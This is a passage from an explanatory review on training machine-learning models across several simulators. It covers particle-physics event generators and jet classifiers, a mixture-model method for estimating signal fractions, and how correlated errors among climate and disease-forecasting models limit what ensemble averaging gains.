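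Nobody can yet calculate hadronisation from first principles, so each generator relies on a model. In Pythia's string model, the force between a separating quark and antiquark stays constant with distance, as if a string connected them, and the string breaks up into hadrons. Herwig's cluster model converts each small group of quarks and gluons left by the shower into hadrons, and Sherpa uses its own version of this model. Pythia also orders the splittings in the shower by transverse momentum, while Herwig orders them by angle.

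Developers tune between 10 and 20 settings in each generator to measured data, but van Beekveld and colleagues consider it almost certain that no choice of settings gives the true model. They also point out that physicists cannot reweight string-model events into cluster-model events, because the two models can produce different kinds and numbers of particles. So varying the settings of Pythia, which uses the string model, does not replace Herwig, which uses the cluster model.

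Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Functional anatomy of Pythia-Herwig differences with Kolmogorov-Arnold networks*, passed the same hard scatterings through both programs to find where they diverge. After the shower, they differed mainly in the number of particles per jet. After hadronisation, they differed mainly in the jets' mass and shape. With all stages switched on, both kinds of difference mattered.

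### What a classifier learns from one generator

A common task is to tell whether a quark or a gluon started a jet. Gluons radiate more, so their jets usually contain more particles. The generators agree fairly well about quark jets, but a typical gluon jet has 45 to 50 particles in Pythia and about 40 in Herwig. A classifier trained on Pythia can therefore learn too large a difference between quark and gluon jets.

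Butter, Dillon and colleagues (2022), in *Performance versus Resilience in Modern Quark-Gluon Tagging*, trained the same network on each of three generators and tested it on all three. The table gives the AUC, which here measures how well a network separates quark jets from gluon jets.

| Test jets | Trained on Pythia | Trained on Sherpa | Trained on Herwig |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.900 | 0.893 | 0.886 |
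| Sherpa | 0.856 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Herwig | 0.804 | 0.820 | 0.833 |

In every row, the network trained and tested on the same generator did best, so each network learned something specific to its generator. But changing the training generator shifted the AUC by at most 0.03, while changing the test generator shifted it by up to 0.10.

In *Exploring the Universality of Hadronic Jet Classification*, Cheung, Chung and colleagues (2022) offer an explanation for why the rules f_k learned from different generators rank jets in nearly the same order but assign them different probabilities. In a simplified calculation, the best classifier just counts the emissions inside a jet. Two generators that disagree about how much quarks and gluons radiate still lead to this rule, although it works better in the generator with more radiation.

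They tested this on jets from Higgs bosons, using Herwig and three versions of Pythia's shower. The AUC varied by about 1 percent with the training sample and by almost 10 percent with the test sample. The training sample had a larger effect on background rejection. At a threshold that kept half of the Higgs jets in Herwig, their best type of network let through one background jet in 19.9 when trained on Herwig and one in 16.9 to 17.7 when trained on a version of Pythia, which is 11 to 15 percent less rejection. The samples were not very independent, because three of the four came from Pythia.

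Training on several generators can do little to improve a classifier's ranking of jets if each generator alone leads to nearly the same ranking. Butter and colleagues tested this by training on mixtures of Pythia and Herwig and holding out Sherpa. The AUC on Sherpa changed smoothly with the share of Pythia and was highest for Pythia alone, but only 0.003 higher than for Herwig alone. The accuracy of the network's probabilities depended much more on the mixture. Training on Pythia made the network overconfident on Sherpa jets, while training on Herwig gave accurate probabilities. No mixture clearly beat the better single generator on either measure, but Pythia was better for AUC and Herwig for the accuracy of the probabilities.

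### Why small errors matter in a measurement

Probabilities matter because physicists usually want to measure how much of a process occurs, not just to sort events. Let κ be the fraction of events that are signal, and suppose a classifier keeps a share ε_s of the signal and ε_b of the background. The share of all events that it keeps is f = κ·ε_s + (1 − κ)·ε_b, so

κ = (f − ε_b)/(ε_s − ε_b).

Experimenters count f in real data but take ε_s and ε_b from the simulation. Suppose the true values are κ = 9.1 percent, ε_s = 50 percent and ε_b = 10 percent. If the simulated ε_b is 11 percent, the formula gives κ = 6.8 percent. With 55,000 events, this error is about six times the statistical uncertainty, and collecting more events does not reduce it. A classifier can therefore be nearly optimal and still give a badly biased measurement, as Cheung and colleagues also stress.

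### Fitting the mixture to real data

Alvarez, Benevedes and colleagues (2026), in *Many Wrongs Make a Right*, estimate κ by combining many simulations, all of which they assume to be wrong. They call the method a template-adapted mixture model. It describes the distribution of the real events as

p(x) = κ·s(x) + (1 − κ)·b(x),

where x is a list of measured features, s the signal distribution and b the background distribution. In a standard analysis, s and b come from one simulation. Here they are adjustable combinations of K components derived from many simulations. The fit to the real data determines κ and the weights of the components at the same time, and needs no labels.

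They try two ways of combining components. The linear version is a weighted average, s(x) = w_1·s_1(x) + … + w_K·s_K(x), and the exponential version is a weighted product,

s(x) = c·s_1(x)^w_1 · … · s_K(x)^w_K,

where c makes the total probability 1. In both versions the weights add up to 1, and the background has its own weights.

If one simulation puts a peak at 120 and another puts it at 130, their equally weighted linear average has either two peaks or one broad one, while an equally weighted product of two bell curves of the same width has a single peak at 125. Butter and colleagues used a product of two distributions when they reweighted Herwig jets by a power of the ratio of Pythia's probability to Herwig's.

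The exponential version also allows negative weights, so it can correct simulations that all err in the same direction. Suppose the true peak is at 0, and two simulations with the same bell shape put it at −0.1 and −0.2. An equal mixture puts it at −0.15, but the exponential version with weights of 2 and −1 puts it at 0. Pooled training cannot do this, because it gives every simulator a positive share. Negative weights can also reach outside the convex hull, to which the theorem about physics engines was limited.

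The first of their two procedures uses the exponential version:

- Train an ensemble of neural networks to tell the chosen simulations apart. Their outputs show how much more likely each event is under one simulation than under another.
- Use these ratios to write the probability of every real event as a function of κ and the weights.
- Find the values that make the real events most probable, and calculate the uncertainty of κ from how quickly the fit worsens away from them.

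The first step relies on telling the simulators apart, the same ability that stops artefacts from cancelling in pooled training. The last step includes a weak penalty that pulls the weights towards equality, because the data contain almost no information about the signal's weights when κ is close to zero. The weights are therefore equal by default and move away from equality only if the real data support it.

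The second procedure sorts the events into 100 bins and uses the linear version. With hundreds of simulations as components, it would have more weights than bins and could fit almost any data with almost any κ. Alvarez and colleagues therefore first condense 500 simulations of each process into a few *topics*, patterns that can be mixed to approximate every simulation. They then calculate a probability distribution for κ and the topic weights, starting from uniform priors.

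Pooled training fixes each simulator's share in advance. In this method the shares depend on the real data under study, so a simulator that describes those data badly can lose its influence. PaletteSim similarly fits its blend of contact models to recorded motions. But the particle physics method needs a large sample of real events and a separate fit for each new sample.

### A toy problem with a known answer

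Alvarez and colleagues first tested the method on points in a plane, with 5,000 signal and 50,000 background points drawn from two bell-shaped distributions. They made 500 distorted versions of each distribution by shifting its centre and changing its spread, and rejected any version that came too close to the truth. The shifts included a constant offset in one direction, so under their rule about 96 percent of the distorted signal distributions have centres displaced to the same side. Mixing the simulations equally would largely keep this shared bias.

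The main score is coverage, the share of repeated experiments in which the stated interval contains the true κ. Intervals of one standard deviation should contain it about 68 percent of the time, but with one randomly chosen simulation each for signal and background, they did so less than 10 percent of the time. The exponential version improved on this for every number of components from 2 to 10, and with 10 it nearly reached the correct coverage. Each result averages over 30 random choices of simulations, with 300 experiments per choice. A small bias remained, partly because of the penalty on the weights.

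This test suits the exponential version unusually well because some combination of five or more components reproduces the true distribution exactly. Each distorted distribution differs from the true one in four numbers, and five weights that must add up to 1 leave four free to choose.

Using 4 or 20 topics per process gave good coverage, while 100 gave slightly too little, probably because the model had begun to fit noise. With 20 topics, the interval extended a little less than 0.04 on either side of the estimate, which is only slightly more than with a single simulation but still wide compared with the true κ of 0.09.

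A version with one topic per process comes closest to pooled training, since it condenses all 500 simulations into one distribution and leaves only κ to fit. Alvarez and colleagues say that it also outperformed a single random simulation, but they give no figures, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from fitting the weights and how much from averaging.

### Pairs of Higgs bosons

The signal in the physics case study is collisions that produce two Higgs bosons, each of which decays into two bottom quarks, giving four jets in the detector. Ordinary collisions produce four jets much more often, and physicists do not usually trust simulations of this background. Alvarez and colleagues paired the jets, calculated the mass of each pair, and kept events with both masses between 110 and 140 GeV, around the Higgs mass of 125 GeV. The two masses were the only inputs. The mixture again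 had 5,000 signal and 50,000 background events.

The 68 percent intervals contained the true κ about 40 percent of the time when the analysis used one randomly chosen simulation for each process. The exponential version reached good coverage with six to eight components, and the linear version did so with 20 topics. In both procedures, the fitted signal and background distributions were closer to the true ones than those of a typical simulation were.

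The intervals had good coverage but were wide. With 20 topics, the interval extended about 0.10 on either side of the estimate, which is more than the true signal fraction of 0.09, so the experiment often could not have distinguished the signal from no signal. Much of this width comes from the difficulty of the task, since even the narrowest intervals from single simulations were not much narrower.

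Pythia produced all the events in this study, including the "real" data, so the simulations did not come from different generators. The 500 versions differed only in three settings of a formula that corrects the measured energy of a jet. A 10 percent change in one of these settings shifts the Higgs peak by about 6 GeV. Alvarez and colleagues drew the wrong settings from a range centred on the true ones, so errors in the two directions roughly balanced, which favours any form of averaging.

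An ordinary analysis would fit the three settings together with κ, which would probably have worked here because the correct values lie within the family. Alvarez and colleagues designed their method for errors that no choice of settings can remove, but this case study has no such error. A harder test would fit a mixture of Pythia and Herwig events to data from Sherpa.

### The spanning condition

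Alvarez and colleagues write that the method works "so long as the relevant physics is spanned by the components". This means that the true signal and background distributions must each be reproduced by some choice of weights. They acknowledge that this will never hold exactly and use the case studies to check whether it holds well enough.

The data constrain only the sum of signal and background, so a fit can describe the data well and still give the wrong κ. For example, if the real background has a slight bump near 125 GeV that no background component contains, the fit can account for it by raising κ. Adding components makes such gaps less likely, but if the background becomes flexible enough to imitate the signal, the data no longer determine κ.

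A developer therefore has to choose the number of components. Alvarez and colleagues judged each choice by comparing its results with the known truth. For real data, they suggest treating each simulation in turn as if it were the real data and checking the coverage. Like any held-out simulator test, this would miss a bias that all the simulations share. They leave for future work a way to choose the number using only the real data.

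### False certainty from agreement between two generators

Particle physicists often estimate generator uncertainty by comparing two generators. In *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026), ATLAS physicists at the LHC evaluate a jet classifier on signal jets from Pythia and from Herwig, and count the full difference in performance as uncertainty. If a classifier performs similarly on both, its uncertainty looks small.

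When uncertainty is estimated from the disagreement between generators, developers have a reason to train classifiers whose output doesn't depend on the generator, using the kind of invariance penalty that cosmologists applied to galaxy-formation codes. Ghosh and Nachman (2021), in *A Cautionary Tale of Decorrelating Theory Uncertainties*, argue that this can reduce the estimated uncertainty without reducing the true error. For example, suppose Herwig differs from Pythia only in the number of particles per jet, and reality differs from both only in how widely the jets spread. A penalty can make the classifier ignore the number of particles. The two generators then agree perfectly, so the estimated uncertainty is zero, but the classifier's error on real data is unchanged.

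Training on two generators can reduce the difference between them without reducing the difference from a third. One study showed this with a classifier that used seven features to separate W boson jets from ordinary quark and gluon jets. It trained one network on Pythia alone and another on both Pythia and Herwig, with a penalty for responding differently to the two, and kept Sherpa as a stand-in for reality. At a threshold that kept 10 percent of the W jets, background rejection differed between Pythia and Herwig by about 40 percent for the Pythia-only network and only about 20 percent for the penalised network. The difference between Pythia and Sherpa was nearly the same for both networks. A physicist with only Pythia and Herwig would therefore have halved the stated uncertainty without justification. The penalty also made the classifier worse at rejecting background.

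Without the penalty, the network trained on both generators performed about as well as the one trained on Pythia alone. Simply pooling the data therefore neither created false certainty nor improved the classifier.

Ghosh and Nachman's second example involves one generator and a continuous setting, the factorisation scale, which marks an arbitrary boundary between two parts of a calculation. An exact result would not depend on it, so physicists vary it by a factor of two to estimate the effect of the terms they left out. Ghosh and Nachman trained a classifier to recognise collisions that produce a single top quark, with a penalty against sensitivity to the scale. The penalty at least halved the sensitivity, but the gap between the simplified calculation and a more accurate one stayed the same or grew, and the classifier rejected only about half as much background.

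Sherpa is a simulator, not real data, and a different penalty or generator could give a different result. In cosmology, the penalty did reduce the average bias on two unseen codes. But a single counterexample shows that agreement between the training simulators is not evidence of accuracy, especially after training has rewarded agreement. Ghosh and Nachman add that training on the third generator as well would not solve the problem, because training would always leave out some other variation.

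The template-adapted mixture model is open to a related error. Its interval for κ widens to the extent that different weights fit the data about equally well, so it does not allow for a mistake that is identical in all the components. Its advantage over the penalty is that it compares the mixture with real events, so a large mistake of this kind may show up as a poor fit.

### Replies and remedies

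Butter and colleagues agree with the warning and add a practical objection to the penalty. In quark-gluon classification, the number of particles is both the best feature and the main difference between Pythia and Herwig, so removing what distinguishes the generators would make the classifier useless. They propose choosing the share of each generator by performance on separate calibration data, then varying the share around the best value to estimate the uncertainty. In their test, labelled Sherpa jets served as the calibration data, whereas real jets have only approximate labels. The best share depended on whether they wanted good ranking or accurate probabilities.

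Comparing two generators is still a common way to measure robustness. *The Pareto Frontier of Resilient Jet Tagging* (2025) trains classifiers on Pythia and measures their resilience by how much their AUC changes on Herwig. Ghosh and Nachman's argument implies that a good score on this measure does not show that a classifier will do well on real jets.

A more fundamental remedy is to split the uncertainty into separate sources. *Beyond Scale Variations* (2024) proposes describing the missing parts of a calculation with parameters that have true but unknown values, so that data can constrain them and physicists can track which predictions share the same error. Ghosh and Nachman consider penalties safe only once such a decomposition is complete. The ATLAS measurement partly separates the sources for background jets by comparing two shower models within Herwig and, separately, two hadronisation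 models within Sherpa that share the same shower.

Hadronisation is harder to describe with a few parameters because the string and cluster models are different theories. *Iterative HOMER with uncertainties* (2025) develops a machine-learned alternative that is more flexible than either model. It can be fitted to measured data and includes estimates of its statistical and systematic uncertainties. Training such a model is difficult because detectors record only the final particles, which are related in a complicated way to the individual steps of hadronisation.

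## Climate: when the simulators share code and errors

A climate model divides the atmosphere and the ocean into grid cells and calculates how air, water and heat move between them. Simplified formulas called parameterisations represent clouds and other processes smaller than a cell, much as they represent star formation in a galaxy code. In the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), research centres run the same experiments on their own models, such as simulating the climate from 1850 to 2014, and share the output. Thirty-three groups from 16 countries took part in the sixth round, CMIP6.

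Machine-learning researchers train on these collections because the observed record is short. Chen, Cui and colleagues had only 11 El Niño events between 1980 and 2021 to analyse (*Towards Long-Range ENSO Prediction with an Explainable Deep Learning Model*, 2025), far too few to train a large network. Climate models can supply thousands of simulated years. Pooling models is also meant to reduce the biases specific to each one, according to *Using Deep Learning to Identify Initial Error Sensitivity for Interpretable ENSO Forecasts* (2024).

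Whether training on several simulators can improve generalisation beyond any one of them depends on how independent their errors are. Climate scientists have studied the independence of model errors since the 1990s, so their results are a good test of the argument that errors cancel in a mixture.

### Forecasting El Niño

El Niño and La Niña are the warm and cold phases of an irregular oscillation in the tropical Pacific that affects rainfall and harvests around the world. Forecasters follow the Niño 3.4 index, which is the sea surface temperature in a strip of the central and eastern equatorial Pacific minus its normal value for the month. They usually call a forecast useful while the correlation between the predicted and observed index stays above 0.5.

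In 2019 Yoo-Geun Ham, Jeong-Hwan Kim and Jing-Jia Luo published a convolutional network that later studies use as a benchmark. According to *Explore the Ideology of Deep Learning in ENSO Forecasts* (2026), they trained it on simulations from 21 CMIP5 models, then fine-tuned it on a reanalysis for 1871 to 1973. A reanalysis combines measurements with a physical model to reconstruct past conditions. They tested the network on another reanalysis for 1984 to 2017, averaging the predictions of four versions of it. In *Use of deep learning (CNN) in predicting ENSO & IOD*, Luo puts the simulated training set at about 2,700 samples, while the fine-tuning data covered only 103 years.

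*Entropic learning enables skilful forecasts of ENSO phase* (2025) reports that the network's correlation with the observed index stayed above 0.5 for forecasts up to 17 months ahead. The network outperformed the leading physics-based forecasts more than six months ahead. Seoul National University's *ENSO Forecast Using the Deep Learning* was still publishing its predictions in September 2025.

Ham and co-workers credited part of this skill to the simulations. They retrained the network with different numbers of simulated samples, but varying the amount of data does not isolate the effect of having many climate models.

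### Pretraining on many climate models since 2025

Recent networks take much the same approach. CTEFNet, by Chen, Cui and colleagues, combines convolutional layers with a transformer and takes nine ocean and atmosphere variables as input. Its forecasts stay above the 0.5 threshold for 20 months on reanalysis data for 1980 to 2021. Earlier networks trained on the same kind of simulations often reached only about 17 months, so the gain came from the network and its inputs, not from a more varied set of simulators.

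*Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models* (2026) reports that CTEFNet was trained on 18 CMIP6 models, with the long-term trend and average seasonal cycle removed separately for each model. This eliminates one type of simulator artefact, because a model whose Pacific is always one degree too cold then looks the same as one with the right average. It also makes it harder for the network to tell which model produced an example. Errors in how a warm patch grows, spreads and fades remain.

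Chen, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Combined dynamical-deep learning ENSO forecasts*, compared pooled training with a more traditional method, averaging several simulators' forecasts. They trained two networks on 31 CMIP6 models, and both had useful skill for about 16 to 18 months. They then compared the networks with eight physics-based forecasting models, which run forward from observed conditions for up to a year. The networks beat six of the eight but only matched the average of all eight, so pooled training did no better than averaging a smaller set of simulators, at least for forecasts of up to a year.

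Averaging the two networks' forecasts with the physics-based average improved the results further. The combined forecast was significantly better than the physics-based average in 67 of 132 combinations of starting month and lead time, better than the first network alone in 68, and better than the second alone in 47. The networks and the physics-based models must therefore make partly different errors, even though the networks learned from the same kind of simulator.

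Fine-tuning on observations added little to the convolutional network's skill in this study. Chen, Jin and colleagues did not fine-tune the other network, a transformer, because earlier work had found that fine-tuning made its forecasts worse. So most of the skill came from the simulations.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models Bridge Deep Learning and Physics in ENSO Forecasting*, found the opposite. They trained two versions of a diffusion model, a network that produces forecasts by gradually removing noise. One was pretrained on CMIP6 simulations and then trained on observation-based data, while the other was trained on observation-based data alone. In forecasts for 2000 to 2023, the pretrained version had useful skill up to 7 months ahead and the other up to 14. The team concludes that pretraining taught the network the climate models' biases, which it then had to unlearn.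 Feng, in *Achieving Explainable ENSO Prediction Using Small Data Training*, likewise argues that climate models' biases limit the networks trained on them.

However, the comparison is confounded by other differences between the two versions, any of which could explain part of the gap. The pretrained version was fine-tuned on data from 1940 to 1979, while the other was trained on data from 1940 to 1999, which added the 20 years closest to the test period. The two versions also covered different regions on different grids, and only the description of the pretrained version mentions removing the trend and the seasonal cycle.

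Lead times are also hard to compare between studies with different test periods. The pretrained model had useful skill up to 26 months ahead when Xu and colleagues tested it on 1980 to 2021. They attribute the poorer results after 2000 partly to changes in El Niño itself.

Simple methods based on observations also do fairly well. *Predictability of El Niño from Delayed Observations* (2026) forecasts the index from a few of its own past values. This clearly beat assuming that present conditions will persist, and more complex models given the same index did not systematically improve on it. *Entropic learning* uses only observations and reanalysis from the satellite era to forecast whether the Pacific will be in a warm, cold or neutral phase, with skill up to two years ahead according to its title. Predicting the phase is a different task from predicting the index, so this does not show that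 the method beats CTEFNet.

Meinshausen, Meinshausen and colleagues (2026), in *GCMagicc v1*, point out that networks for weather forecasting can learn from past observations, but the future climate will not simply repeat the past. Networks that project it will probably still need simulations. Seasonal forecasting falls between weather forecasting and long-term climate projection. Palma, Peraza and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven Seasonal Climate Predictions via Variational Inference and Transformers*, trained a model on CMIP6 simulations and tested it on reanalysis data. Most of its skill in predicting temperature came from the warming trend, but they found some additional skill in regions that respond to known distant influences.

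These studies mostly compare pooled pretraining with physics-based forecasts, other networks or no pretraining. They don't compare it with pretraining on the same number of simulated years from the best single climate model, so the El Niño results show that simulations can help but not how much of the benefit comes from using many simulators.

### What correlated errors do to an average

Suppose K climate models each estimate some quantity, such as the rainfall at a given place. The error of model k can be written as

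e_k = b + c + u_k.

Here b is a fixed bias that all the models share. The term c is also the same in every model, but it varies from place to place and averages to zero. The term u_k is specific to model k. If the variable part of each model's error has variance σ², and any two models' errors have correlation ρ, then c has variance ρσ² and u_k has variance (1 − ρ)σ².

Averaging the models reduces only the u_k, whose variance falls to (1 − ρ)σ²/K. The error of the mean therefore has variance

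σ²[(1 − ρ)/K + ρ].

The mean of n independent models would have variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent models that the K models are worth:

K_eff = K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ).

| Correlation ρ | 3 models | 8 models | 24 models | Unlimited models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 8 | 24 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 4.7 | 7.3 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

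Even a weak correlation greatly reduces the effective size of a large collection. With ρ = 0.1, 24 models are equivalent to about 7 independent ones, and no number of models is equivalent to more than 10. A small mixture loses less, so a developer with three physics engines should worry more about their common bias than about a correlation of 0.1.

The shared bias b adds b² to the mean squared error regardless of the number of models, and K_eff does not include it. Similarly, a nonzero average artefact remained in the linear example regardless of the number of simulators.

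### How independent climate models are

Climate models share a great deal of code. Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019) review the evidence in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* and describe CMIP as an "ensemble of opportunity", because it includes whatever models the centres can contribute and was not designed to cover the range of plausible models. Centres borrow components from one another, read the same literature and evaluate their models against the same observations.

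In 2011 and 2013, Reto Knutti and co-workers drew up a family tree of the models based on how similar their simulated temperature and rainfall were. They did not look at the code, yet the groups closely matched which models shared components. In 2018, Julien Boé counted the components that models had in common and found that sharing even one identical component, whether atmosphere, ocean, land or sea ice, made two models' results measurably more alike. Kuma (2022), in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, reports that the problem worsened between CMIP5 and CMIP6.

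Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, estimated how many independent models the 24 in CMIP3 were equivalent to. They compared each model's average climate for 1979 to 1999 with observations of 35 quantities, including rainfall, cloudiness and wind, and mapped the errors. The models' error maps were similar. For rainfall, the correlation between each model's error map and the average of all the models' maps ranged from 0.52 to 0.81.

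They subtracted this common pattern from each model's errors and estimated the effective number of models in two ways. One method gave about 9 and the other 7.5. When they kept the common pattern, the second method gave only 3 to 4. Twelve models supplied about 75 percent of the information in all 24, and adding a 25th would have increased the total by 1 to 1.5 percent.

The figure of 7.5 is close to the 7.3 in the table, but the two measure different things. The second method calculates M_eff = (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of correlations between the models' errors. For M models, this equals

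M/(1 + (M − 1)q),

where q is the average squared correlation between two different models. Squaring makes a correlation of −0.3 count as much as one of +0.3, although negative correlations help errors to cancel. The result of 7.5 implies a typical correlation of about 0.3 in either direction, while the ordinary average correlation was close to zero once the common pattern was gone. The effective number therefore measures how varied the models are, and only indirectly how much averaging them will help.

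The raw correlations, which include the common pattern, are more informative about averaging. The average correlation between two models' errors was between about 0.2 and 0.6, depending on the quantity. At 0.4, 24 models are equivalent to about 2.4 independent ones under the variance formula, and the typical error of their mean is about a third smaller than that of a single model. This fits the observation in RealClimate (2018) that the average of all the models usually has more skill than any one of them.

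Shared code explains only part of the similarity. Pennell and Reichler found nine pairs of models with significantly correlated errors, and in every pair the models came from the same centre or shared code. But removing one model from six of these groups raised the effective number of models by less than 10 percent. Similar resolutions, numerical methods and parameterisations plausibly explain the rest. Pennell and Reichler's estimate covers the average climate of the recent past, and models that agree about that may still disagree about future warming.

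### When correlated errors are not the models' fault

Part of the correlation between models' errors can come from the real climate, which varies chaotically. Even a perfect model would therefore not produce a warm year at the same time as the real world did.

Suppose that each model and the real climate are independent draws from one distribution with variance s². The error of model i is m_i − o, where m_i is the model's value and o is the observed one. Each error has variance 2s², and any two errors have covariance s² because both contain o. Their correlation is therefore 0.5 even though the models are independent. The error of the mean of K models has variance s²(1 + 1/K), which stays above s², the unpredictable part of the climate, however many models are averaged.

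Abramowitz and colleagues contrast this view with the older assumption that each model equals the truth plus its own independent error, which would give a correlation of zero. Which view applies depends on the question. Averages over many decades are close to their first case, in which a perfect model should match the observations, but the temperature in a single year depends heavily on chance. A developer who measures correlated errors between simulators should therefore check how much of the correlation comes from noise in the real data.

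Agreement between models can also be a good sign. All climate models use the same equations for fluid motion, and Abramowitz and colleagues argue that this should not count as dependence, because observations support those equations well. Independence matters for the parts that observations do not settle, such as the treatment of clouds. Independence is hard to measure in those parts alone, because two models can reach the same rainfall through different mechanisms.

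### Weighting, pruning and testing

The most direct response to dependence is to give similar models less weight. Suppose three models each have error variance σ², two are exact copies, and the third is independent. Equal weights give the mean an error variance of 5σ²/9, or 0.56σ². Giving each copy a quarter of the weight and the independent model half lowers this to 0.50σ². This improves accuracy only slightly, but a scientist who treats the three as independent will expect a variance of 0.33σ² and be too confident.

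Real models are rarely exact copies, so researchers need a measure of similarity. *A Representative Democracy to Reduce Interdependency in a Multi-Model Ensemble* (Sanderson, Knutti and Caldwell, 2015) belongs to a line of work that weights each model by its distance from the other models and from observations. The distance from observations is needed because two accurate models will resemble each other simply by being close to the truth.

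Such weights are fragile. Nadja Herger and co-workers found in 2018 that the best subset of models changed with the variable, the period and even the set of observations used to choose it. Choosing models for accuracy without regard to dependence could give a worse average than choosing them at random. They also ran a test that treated one model's simulated future as the truth. A subset chosen to match past average temperature still did well in the 21st century, but one chosen to match the past warming trend did not.

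Scarce data also limit how well weights can be fitted, as they did for the mixtures of event generators in particle physics. Abramowitz and colleagues suggest as a rough rule that a fit needs about ten data points per model. Most applications have 60 years or less of good observations, so yearly values would support weights for only about six models. Measurements from many places add data, but neighbouring places tend to vary together.

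For general use, they recommend the much simpler rule of using one model per institution. In CMIP5 this gave results similar to more elaborate methods. The user still has to remove near-copies submitted by different institutions, and may keep two models from one institution if they differ substantially. The rule will work less well as institutions share more components, and Pennell and Reichler's results suggest that removing duplicates recovers only a little independence.

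In climate science, a held-out simulator test treats one model's output as the truth and checks whether the other models can predict its future climate. Near-copies of the held-out model must be removed first, or the test will be too easy. *Transferring climate change physical knowledge* (2023) did this for neural networks by repeating its leave-one-out test without any model that shared the held-out model's atmosphere component. Meinshausen and colleagues leave out whole families of related models in one of their tests.

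Other studies use a weaker test. *Towards Unified Diffusion Models for Multi-Model Climate Emulation at Scale* (2025) trained one network on nine CMIP6 models and held out the future simulations of three, but included their historical simulations in training, so the network had already learned what those three models' climates look like.

*Deep learning reveals enhanced ENSO predictability under historical anthropogenic forcing* tested El Niño forecasts on 31 CMIP6 models, leaving out one at a time. In 26 of them, forecasts were better for the industrial-era climate than for the preindustrial one. The study was designed to compare the two climates, so the result does not show how the number of training models affects forecasts of the real Pacific. Abramowitz and colleagues consider leave-one-out tests necessary but not sufficient, again because of shared bias.

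Some researchers label each training example with the climate model that produced it instead of reducing the models' influence. Meinshausen and colleagues train their main network on 32 CMIP6 models and a reanalysis, and include this label so that the network can learn each model's biases, much as PaletteSim did for physics engines.

### A comparison with disease forecasting

Epidemiologists have had the same problem with COVID-19 forecasts. In *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, Dudley and Eisenberg (2026) examined forecasts coordinated by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Between April 2020 and November 2021, the combination of 28 models had 66 percent of the error of a baseline that repeats the latest observation. The best single model had 67 percent and the median model 87 percent.

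In a related set of case forecasts, the average correlation between two models' errors was about 0.60. For 28 models, the formula above predicts a typical error 78 percent as large as a single model's. The combination's actual error was 76 percent of the median model's. The close match is partly luck, since the two figures cover different periods and sets of models, but correlation of this size is enough to explain why 28 models were hardly better than the best one.

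Dudley and Eisenberg argue that teams should value a model for what it adds to the combination, even if it is less accurate alone. Suppose a new model's typical error is s times that of the existing combination. A standard result on combining forecasts shows that, with the best choice of weights, adding the model helps whenever the correlation between its errors and the combination's errors is below 1/s. A model with errors 1.5 times as large is worth including if the correlation is below 0.67.

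Two proposed remedies for shared errors are to train models with a penalty for making the same errors as the combination, and to group similar models before averaging. Both require past forecasts and known outcomes. The correlations also change over time, so forecasters would have to keep re-estimating them.
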